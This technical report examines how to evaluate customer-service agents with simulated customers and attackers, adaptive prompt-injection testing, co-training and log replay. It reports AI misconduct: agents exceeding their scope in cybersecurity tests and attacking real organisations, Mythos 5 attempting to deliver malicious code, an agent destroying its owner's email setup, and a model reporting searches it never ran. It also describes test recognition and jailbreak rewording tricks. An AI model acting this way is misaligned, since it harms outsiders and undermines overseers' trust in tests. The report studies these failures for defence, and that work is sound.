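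OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train its production models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, a model from four months earlier, on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. Without the underlying rates, an operator can't tell whether this is a fall from 6% to 1% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and that difference would matter against persistent attackers. The newer model may also do better on attacks similar to GPT-Red's than on unfamiliar ones, because OpenAI trained it against GPT-Red. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. The comparison with humans is still strong evidence that a trained attacker can search a given scenario more effectively than people, but it doesn't test whether the attacker would have come up with the scenario.

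### Comparing simulated customers with people

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with their 451 human participants on the 165 tasks of τ-bench. For each behaviour, such as being polite, they calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is how often the simulator does it and H is how often people do. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48. Averages of such scores cover four aspects of behaviour. Two further scores compare how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate the conversation. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six.

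| Score | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Amount of information per message | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification and uncertainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the conversation | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The last column compares groups of people with each other, so it shows the best result a simulator could reasonably achieve. About two thirds of the gap comes from style and ratings. On the agent's success rate, the best simulator was nearly as close to people as one group of people was to another. An operator that only wants to know how often its agent succeeds may therefore find that score more useful than the whole index.

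The agent nevertheless succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, at rates of up to 77.8% compared with 63.6%. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start, and when something went wrong, they politely tried another approach where a person might have complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Testing a refund agent only with such customers would miss the conversations most likely to confuse it.

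More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation all scored below the best general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt that described how real customers behave. On 50 tasks, the prompt made some of the simulated users' habits more human but lowered the index for GPT-5-mini from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed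 with simulated customers, and 39% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers had been 60%.

The first error is probably smaller than it looks. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five. Some of the tasks that seemed impossible were therefore likely to go better on a second try, whether the users were simulated or human. The same effect can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent's average across all retail tasks was about 68%, so chance would more likely have raised that group's success rate. But each level of difficulty had only three tasks, so both figures are rough.

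The simulated customers represented some people worse than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants over 55 the gap was 19 points, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The shop could miss a problem like this if all its simulated customers wrote in the same polished English.

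Simulation can also mislead the shop about what to repair. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations and 24% of those with people. Human customers more often misunderstood their task or did only part of it. A shop that studied only simulated failures might keep correcting tool calls when its agent mainly needed to notice that a customer was confused.

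Risky-Bench seems more encouraging. Zheng and colleagues repeated the delivery tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer, and report that the ranking of the seven agents didn't change. Their figures do show one change, with the agent running on GPT-4.1 moving from the fourth-highest attack success rate (48.8%) to the second-highest (54.4%). With 250 tasks per agent, chance could easily explain this. Results for individual kinds of attack changed by as much as 25 points, but each kind covers only 50 tasks.

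These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. In Risky-Bench, the ranking of agents mostly held because the safest and least safe were about 35 points apart, and changing the simulator moved no agent's overall rate by more than 6 points. *Lost in Simulation* tested whether the success rate itself was accurate, and for that a nine-point shift matters. Risky-Bench also compared two simulators only with each other, so their agreement could not rule out that both were more cooperative than real people.

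The shop can therefore rely on a simulator to distinguish a very good agent from a very bad one. But versions 2.4 and 2.5 may differ by much less than two simulators do. The shop should test both versions with the same simulated customers, repeat the comparison with a second model playing the customers, and doubt the result if the winner changes. Zhou and colleagues also recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from every domain, to see whether the main conclusions hold.

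No comparable study covers simulated adversaries. A model that is too polite when playing a customer may also be too timid when playing a fraudster, which would make the agent look safer than it is. A simulated attacker that sees the agent's reasoning or the result of the success check makes the agent look less safe than it is.

### What human testers notice

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tested a group of live agents, choosing their own goals. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, a chat server and files that lasted between sessions, and they could run commands on their own virtual machines. The study describes eleven cases of failure and several attempts that the agents resisted.

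In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion, and with the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the setup. In another case, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, then handed over the whole email, including the number.

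A simulated adversary could have found the second failure, since a program can search the agent's output for the number. The first is much harder to specify in advance. Few testers would think to list "the agent destroys its owner's email setup" as a forbidden outcome, and an automated attacker built to extract a secret stops when its check finds one. People notice damage they weren't looking for. The staff and journalists who tested Project Vend's shop also invented elections and board decisions that its operators had not prepared for.

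Human testing has its own limits. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and didn't estimate how often they happen. Their agents were early prototypes with few restrictions on their tools, so a refund agent with three narrow tools should have fewer ways to fail. Twenty researchers also can't repeat two weeks of testing after every prompt edit.

Once human testers discover a kind of failure, an operator can use simulated adversaries to search for more examples of it. Suppose a tester finds that the shop's agent will cancel a customer's whole order to settle a complaint about one item. The shop can add "order cancelled without the customer's confirmation" to its forbidden outcomes, write a check that reads the order database, and have several attacker models look for other ways to cause it.

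## When agents overfit to the adversaries they are tested on

Suppose the shop spends a month hardening its refund agent against one attacker model. After each round, it reads the attacks that worked, edits the prompt or the returns policy, and runs the attacker again. By the end, the attacker gets a forbidden refund in 2% of its attempts. Then the shop tries an attacker model it hasn't used before, which succeeds in 20% of its attempts.

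### The overfitting gap

The difference between the two rates is the overfitting gap:

gap = attack success rate against new adversaries − attack success rate against the adversaries used in tuning.

For the refund agent, the difference is 20% − 2%, or 18 points. If 100 people a day each try to cheat the agent out of £40 and succeed about as often as the second attacker, the shop loses £800 a day. The shop would have expected to lose £80 a day based on the familiar attacker's results.

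Some of the gap may have nothing to do with overfitting, since the second attacker could simply be more skilful. The shop can check by running both attackers on the version from before the month of tuning. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Familiar attacker | New attacker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| After tuning | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| Improvement | 28 points | 14 points | |

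The new attacker was 4 points ahead before tuning. The gap grew by another 14 points during tuning because only half of the improvement carried over to the new attacker. If the new attacker had started at 48% and the gap after tuning were still 18 points, both attackers' success rates would have fallen by 28 points. In that case, the agent would have faced a stronger opponent but would not have overfitted.

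### Phrases, quirks and refusals

An agent can get a low attack success rate in tests without becoming hard to deceive, because it may have learned only the attacker's phrasing. If the familiar attacker usually writes that "the store manager has authorised this", the agent may learn to reject that sentence but accept the same lie in other words. OpenAI's paper *GPT-Red* (2026) gives overfitting as a reason for training an attacker, since collections of recorded attacks are small and models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that even models trained to resist attacks often comply when someone rewrites a request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They attribute this to training that reduces errors on its own examples but covers too little of what people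 might write.

The agent may also have learned the simulator's quirks. If the simulated fraudster always leaves after two refusals, an agent that just repeats its refusal will beat him every time, but may fail against a person who keeps going for an hour. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn that simplistic or predictable simulated attackers produce brittle defences that have little success on real networks. Their warning is based on the judgement of 25 workshop participants who specialise in agents that defend computer networks, rather than on measurements.

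Finally, the agent may refuse too much. An agent that declines every refund never loses to an attacker, so its overfitting gap is zero. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found milder forms of this in models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. The models rejected harmless text because it came late in the prompt, contained words common in attacks, or covered a topic missing from the training data. A refund agent that rejects messages for containing such words might turn away an honest customer who writes "ignore my last message, I meant the toaster".

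Each fault needs a different test:

| What the agent has learned | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The attacker's phrasing | The same trick, reworded or translated |
| The simulator's quirks | The same goal and story, with a different model or a person playing the attacker |
| To refuse too much | Honest customers with valid claims, some of whose messages resemble attacks |

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

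In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 recent defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to get harmful information out of a model). Researchers usually test such defences with a fixed list of attacks, or with weak automatic attackers that ignore how the defence works. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues used attackers that had considerable resources and adapted to each defence, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

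The difference of around 90 points doesn't measure only overfitting, because the new attackers were also much stronger. Even so, a score near zero on the original tests was evidently almost useless for predicting how a defence would hold up against a determined attacker.

The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and few people would put that much effort into a £40 refund. The 90% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how well an ordinary dishonest customer could do against the shop, unless an expert publishes a trick that works.

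### Training with predictable or incomplete customers

Overfitting to a simulator can be especially severe in reinforcement learning, because training reinforces any habit that raises the reward, even one that works only on the simulator. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, tested this with simulated customers instead of attackers. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer service tasks and rewarded it for bringing the database closer to the correct end state. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in two versions, one at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its replies predictable, and one at 1.0, which makes them vary.

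The agent trained with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher rewards. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. On the retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's score held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first agent's. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in testing as well as training, the first agent's score stayed high to the end, so an operator who used the same simulator for both would have missed the decline.

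The higher reward is weak evidence on its own, since a predictable customer may be easier to serve. The drop in the score with GPT-4.1 is better evidence, because the agent got worse with one customer while still doing well with another. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned phrases that drew extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they infer this from the scores.

Their headline result may be slightly inflated in the same way. Their best agent scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, close to GPT-5's 80.0%. But that agent was both trained and tested with DeepSeek-V3.2, at the higher temperature, as the customer, whereas GPT-5 was tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

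Harder simulated users don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with strong users, who gave complete replies, and with weak users, whose replies reached the agent with some sentences replaced by "[inaudible]". They tested every agent with both kinds of user, on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a benchmark for booking restaurants, hotels and trains. The table shows success rates for the larger of their two models. Each sentence of a weak user's reply had a 40% chance of being lost.

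| Trained with | τ²-bench, strong user | τ²-bench, weak user | ToolWOZ, strong user | ToolWOZ, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Strong user | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Weak user | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

The agent trained with strong users lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench when its customer became weak. Most of this loss probably comes from the missing information, which makes the tasks harder for any agent, rather than from overfitting to cooperative customers. The untrained model lost 14.7 points, even though it had not been trained with any customer.

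Training with weak users didn't help either. When tested with weak users, the agent trained with them did about as well as the agent trained with strong users on both benchmarks. When tested with strong users, it did worse on τ²-bench. On ToolWOZ, telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask for the missing information five times as often but had almost no effect on success.

Bao and colleagues did get better results by changing how the agent learned. In their method, the agent writes down what the task needs and what is still missing, and training compares its actions with those in other runs that reached the same situation. With weak users on ToolWOZ, the smaller model's success rate was 76.8%, compared with 72.0% under standard training. An operator that adds difficult users or attackers to an agent's training therefore has to measure whether the agent has learned to handle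 them.

The study covers only one kind of difficulty, missing details marked "[inaudible]". Real customers may leave out details without any such marker, and dishonest ones may give false ones instead.

### Varied and held-out adversaries

One remedy is to tune the agent against many kinds of attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which sorts attack prompts into a grid, for instance by style of attack and type of risk. A language model rewrites existing prompts into new ones, and a second model ranks them by how well they work. Searching for effective prompts in every cell prevents the collection from filling up with variations on one successful trick. The shop could build a similar grid from the lie (the parcel never came, a manager approved the refund) and the manner (friendly, angry, confused).

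Models fine-tuned on the collected prompts became more resistant to unseen attacks and to new rounds of Rainbow Teaming, without becoming less helpful. Hu and colleagues train on a wide range of likely prompts and responses generated by a different kind of language model, and report substantially more robust models than earlier methods produced. Both results concern harmful answers to prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that hold long conversations and use tools.

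To test whether the agent's learning generalizes, the shop also needs an attacker that it doesn't use for tuning. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes two small models trained to protect the interests of the person they act for, which includes not leaking private information to an opponent. Both trained only against a Qwen model. For one of them, leakage fell by 43.4 points against that opponent and by 37.6 points against Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not used in its training, so 86.5% of the improvement carried over.

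This is consistent with the failure of the 12 defences because the two tests differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 was merely unfamiliar to the agent, while the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study had considerable resources and adapted to each defence. An agent can handle an unfamiliar adversary well and still lose to an expert who has studied it. The shop should test against both if it can.

Held-out attackers, like held-out test cases, become less reliable with repeated use, so developers should save one for the final decision on each release and replace it afterwards.

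### Training the attacker and the agent together

In co-training, the attacker and the agent take turns learning, each against a recent version of the other, so the agent has no fixed opponent to memorise. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used co-training in *AdvSim2Real* to protect a small web agent against prompt injection. They point out that StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two defences that adaptive attackers have broken, were trained on attacks prepared in advance.

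Their training takes place on a simulated web, where a language model called a world model predicts what the page will show after each click. It has two stages:

1. **Practice without attacks.** One model writes tasks, and the agent attempts each several times. If the agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the task writer earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, less a penalty for repetitive tasks. The reward is highest for tasks that the agent solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves.
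2. **Practice with attacks.** An attacker model adds one misleading notice to a page during the task. It earns a reward only if a run that succeeded without the notice now fails, so it gets no credit for the agent's own mistakes. The agent then trains on new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and tasks without attacks.

Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent on 150 form-filling tasks, with a judge model deciding whether it had completed each one. They used three attackers saved from the training and Kimi-K3, a much larger model that had taken no part in it. These are completion rates, so higher is better:

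| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.89% | 81.33% | 6.44 points |
| Attackers from training | 48.07% | 57.48% | 9.41 points |
| Kimi-K3 | 23.00% | 30.72% | 7.72 points |

Before training, the agent did 25 points worse against Kimi-K3 than against the familiar attackers. After training, it did almost 27 points worse, so most of the gap is due to Kimi-K3 being a stronger attacker. Without the before-training scores in the first column, the gap would look like severe overfitting. About four fifths of the agent's gain against the familiar attackers carried over to Kimi-K3, though that figure is rough because the results against Kimi-K3 varied by about 3 points between runs.

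It is less clear that the attacks caused the gain. Practice without attacks had already raised completion against the familiar attackers to 54.34%, two thirds of the total improvement. An agent that skipped this stage and trained only with attacks reached 57.04%, so agents seem to learn much the same thing from either stage. Hashmi and colleagues didn't test the agent from the first stage against Kimi-K3, and the agent trained in both stages may have done better there partly because it was better at filling in forms.

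The simulated web also sometimes displays a value that the agent never entered, and the judge can accept a wrong calculation. When Hashmi and colleagues ran the tasks in a real browser without attacks and checked the submitted forms by program, the untrained agent succeeded 25.56% of the time, compared with 74.89% in simulation. After the first stage, it succeeded 44.44% of the time in the real browser and 79.33% in simulation. The agent's ordinary skill therefore did improve, although the simulated success rates were much too high.

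The agent from the second stage was not run in the browser, so the 9.41 points depend entirely on the judge and the simulated web. The simulation may also have distorted the attacks. Kimi-K3's notices appeared on the page in only 72% to 81% of runs, and nobody checked whether each task was still possible after a notice appeared.

### Scoring by the worst attackers

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied how many attackers a fair test needs. Their agents control simulated robots, and the attackers slightly distort what the robots sense. They trained six defences and tested each against 432 attackers, which used the same method with different training settings. For each defence, they picked out the 5% of attackers that did the most damage, about 22, and measured how much these groups overlapped with the Jaccard similarity:

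J(A, B) = number of attackers in both groups / number of attackers in at least one.

If two groups of 22 share 4 attackers, the similarity is 4/40, or 0.1. Andam and colleagues found low similarities between the defences, so the best settings against one were usually not the best against another. An evaluator who tunes an attacker on one agent and reuses it on a second may conclude that the second is more robust when it only has different weaknesses.

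How well a defence works also depends on the kind of attacker. With one defence, a walking robot scored 5,781 points when there was no attacker. Its lowest scores against two kinds of attacker were 4,701 and 3,737, but a third kind reduced its score to 1,624.

Language agents are very different from simulated robots, but Jain and colleagues' replays suggest a similar conclusion, since inputs that had beaten one model seldom beat another. When the shop compares versions 2.4 and 2.5, it should therefore let each attacker adapt to both versions, with the same number of attempts against each version.

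With many attackers, the shop also has to choose how to combine their results. An average can hide a disaster. Among five agents that Andam and colleagues compared, both the mean and the median favoured one that failed catastrophically against some attackers over one that never did. They recommend conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of the average result against the worst few per cent of attackers. For attack success rates, the shop would rank its N attackers from most to least successful, s₁ to s_N, and calculate

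CVaR_α = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m) / m, where m = α × N.

Suppose the shop tests two candidate versions against 20 attackers:

| | 19 attackers | The other attacker | Average | Worst 5% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2% each | 60% | 4.9% | 60% | 31% |
| Candidate B | 6% each | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The average favours candidate A. But the twentieth attacker's trick could spread among customers, so candidate B is the safer choice.

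The ranking can depend on α. For the walking robot, Andam and colleagues' method did better than one rival against the worst 2% of attackers but worse against larger shares. The shop should choose α before it sees the results, and should choose a small one if a single successful attack could do serious harm.

Worst-case scores are also more sensitive to chance than averages. If all 20 attackers have a true success rate of 6% and each makes 50 attempts, the luckiest will appear to succeed about 13% of the time. The shop can correct for this by rerunning the most successful attackers and counting only the new attempts.

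Testing against a large set of attackers also takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per agent, and testing six defences took about 8,300 hours of processor time for each kind of robot. They tried to save time by randomly sampling up to 56 settings. Larger samples came closer to the full search's strongest attacker, but none produced a stronger one.

### What fixed tests can still do

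A fixed test still catches regressions, so the shop has a reason to keep its old tests even if agents overfit to familiar attacks, rather than replace them with new attackers for every release. Hashmi and colleagues gave every version of the agent the same 150 tasks, which let them follow individual tasks. In each of the first three rounds of training, the agent improved on 23 to 28 tasks and got worse on 19 to 21. Some of these changes are due to chance, since each version attempted a task only three times. But with new tasks in each round, a small change in the average would have hidden the losses.

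This is a good reason to keep the recorded attacks in the regression suite. But if those attacks rarely succeed, that doesn't predict how often new ones will, because the shop has spent months editing the agent until the old attacks failed.

Keeping the same adaptive attacker doesn't provide a fixed test either, because it sends different attacks to different versions.

The shop can therefore track how often recorded attacks succeed and how often new attackers do. If the rate for recorded attacks rises from 2% to 6% after an edit, and repeated runs confirm the rise, the edit has weakened the agent. If the rate for new attackers rises from 20% to 24% between releases, either the agent has become weaker or this release's attackers are stronger. To tell which, the shop has to run the same new attackers against the previous version.

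## Sandbox tests, replayed traffic and live experiments

Version 2.5 of the refund agent has passed the shop's regression suite and withstood simulated attacks, but it has not yet served real customers. The shop can test it in stages, under increasingly realistic conditions. In a deployment simulation, the new version continues recorded conversations. In a shadow run, it processes live requests, but its actions don't take effect and version 2.4 still serves the customers. In a canary release, it handles a small share of live traffic. In a randomized live comparison, the shop assigns customers to the two versions at random.

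| Setting | Realism | Who can come to harm | Can the operator undo it? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Invented requests, stand-in tools | Nobody, if the isolation holds | Yes, by resetting the environment | Whether the agent fails in a chosen situation |
| Deployment simulation | Real past requests, mostly simulated tool results | People in the recordings, if their data leaks | Yes, except for a leak | Rough rates of the more common failures |
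| Shadow run | Today's requests, but customers answer the old version | The same people | Yes, except for a leak | Where the two versions would act differently |
| Canary release | Real customers and tools | The customers who get the new version, and anyone its actions affect | Only as far as each action is reversible | Whether the new version fails badly in ordinary use |
| Randomized comparison | Real customers and tools | The same, but usually more of them | Only as far as each action is reversible | How much the new version changes a measured outcome |

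Huo and colleagues note that testing a whole task requires a deployed or nearly deployed environment, and that developers lack practical tools for controlling the outside services an agent uses. Operators who want realistic tests therefore have to either do more engineering work or put other people at risk. The entry "nobody" for sandboxes also turned out to be too optimistic in 2026.

### Evaluation awareness

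A sandbox test is informative only if the agent behaves there as it would in deployment. A model might recognize that it is in a test if, for example, the order database contains only twelve orders or every customer has the same surname. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change what the model does.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can recognise tests. They gave a second copy of the model complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

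A model that can recognize a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider the possibility while working, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from these tests, depending on the kind of test, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

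Newer models make sandbox results even harder to interpret because they may suspect they are being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded whether they attacked outsiders unconnected to the task. A model that believes the outsiders are simulated has less reason to hold back, so the test may overstate the danger. The test may also understate it, if the model behaves well because it believes someone is grading its conduct.

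Both suspicions were common in some models. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and in only 2% did it consider that it might be in an alignment test. When asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time. Anthropic's later models made such attempts in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

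They tested whether a belief that the target was simulated could excuse Mythos 5's attack by restarting a recorded run with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person on the real internet. The model continued the attack in every run they observed. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as evidence of an alignment failure even if the model has written that nothing is real. That seems right as a precaution, although it doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs in real use. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, in which case searching its written reasoning would not reveal this.

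Evaluation awareness is a smaller problem for the shop than for a developer testing for deliberate misconduct, because an agent that misreads a delivery date probably does so whether or not it suspects a test. The shop can still use the method of giving a model a mixture of sandbox and live traces, asking it which are which, and removing any clues that reveal the sandbox.

### Tests that reached real systems

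In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke out of their sandboxes. In July 2026, two other organisations found that agents in their tests had reached real systems through an open internet connection, without having to break out.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to three real organisations. One organisation lost credentials and exposed several hundred rows of production data. A malicious software package, public for about an hour, ran on 15 real machines. The tests took place in environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps to run such evaluations, and several parts of the set-up had failed:

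- The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had checked every route out.
- One fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to human oversight.
- The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag it had to retrieve.
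- Nobody watched the runs in real time or reviewed the transcripts and network logs thoroughly enough afterwards. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of them. A list of every outside address the test machines contacted would have revealed the open connection far more quickly.

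One vendor's mistake can also affect several customers. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July of an incident involving OpenAI's models. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue in one scenario. That explanation fits Anthropic's incident with the matching name better than the company's other two incidents, which involved different scenarios.

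The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

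UK AISI had accepted the risk of open access for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. In some runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions also exceeded the scope. The instructions did not prohibit using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. The institute had no monitoring designed for the evaluation, but its general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

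UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but in the most serious case the last obstacle was a volunteer who maintained a public software project and refused to accept malicious code. The 10 affected runs are 8% of the total, which is a poor estimate of the risk elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because all of them used variants of the same difficult challenge, 43 used Mythos 5, and some agents reused accounts that others had left behind.

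Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments make that view harder to accept for Mythos 5. An operator can close the connection without settling the question, and doing so would have kept the agents in both sets of tests from reaching outsiders.

Three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for such tests on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend an allowlist (a short list of permitted network addresses), a monitored gateway for any access the task requires, and decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. They also recommend that operators test the containment before relying on it. SC Media's commentary argues that customers should be able to learn later whether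 a misconfigured harness affected their runs, so evaluators would need to record each configuration.

Most of this takes little work for the refund agent. The sandbox needs a stand-in payment tool with no real credentials and a network that connects to nothing else. Fictional customers can have addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for examples, so a stray email never reaches a real person with the same name.

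### Replaying production conversations

Instead of inventing requests, an operator can reuse real ones. Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
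4. Have judge models count the known kinds. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, apply the same judges to real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

In the kettle case, the shop would give version 2.5 the conversation up to the customer's request and see whether it declines. Repeating this with thousands of randomly chosen conversations would let the shop forecast the wrongful refund rate.

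Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They removed identifying details and included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised the forecasts after the release because they had improved the method, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. These are some of the results, per 100,000 responses:

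| Kind of misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Over three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The high correlation is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always many times more common than others, so even a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change could achieve one.

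The simulation did no better overall than that simple assumption. It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, and its average score was no better. It came closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. An operator can't know in advance which group a kind will fall into.

The simulation was more useful for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall, which it did correctly for 84% of the rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older method, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some kinds of misbehaviour. On those, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the older method in 7. An operator can therefore treat a forecast rise as a reason to investigate before release, without relying on the exact figure.

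The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Because the users' requests matched those in deployment, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated and real environments. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

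Using the recorded conversations also solved much of the problem of evaluation awareness. On all three measures, rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but not accurate enough to justify approving a release.

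### Tool results that never happened

Conversations in which the agent uses tools are harder to replay. Suppose version 2.4 looked up an order and refunded it, whereas version 2.5 first asks the courier for proof of delivery. The log contains no answer from the courier because version 2.4 never made that request. Letting version 2.5 use the live tools would provide an answer, but it could cause the harm that the shop is trying to forecast.

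Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the missing results. They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, which are hard to simulate because one session can include hundreds of tool calls. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

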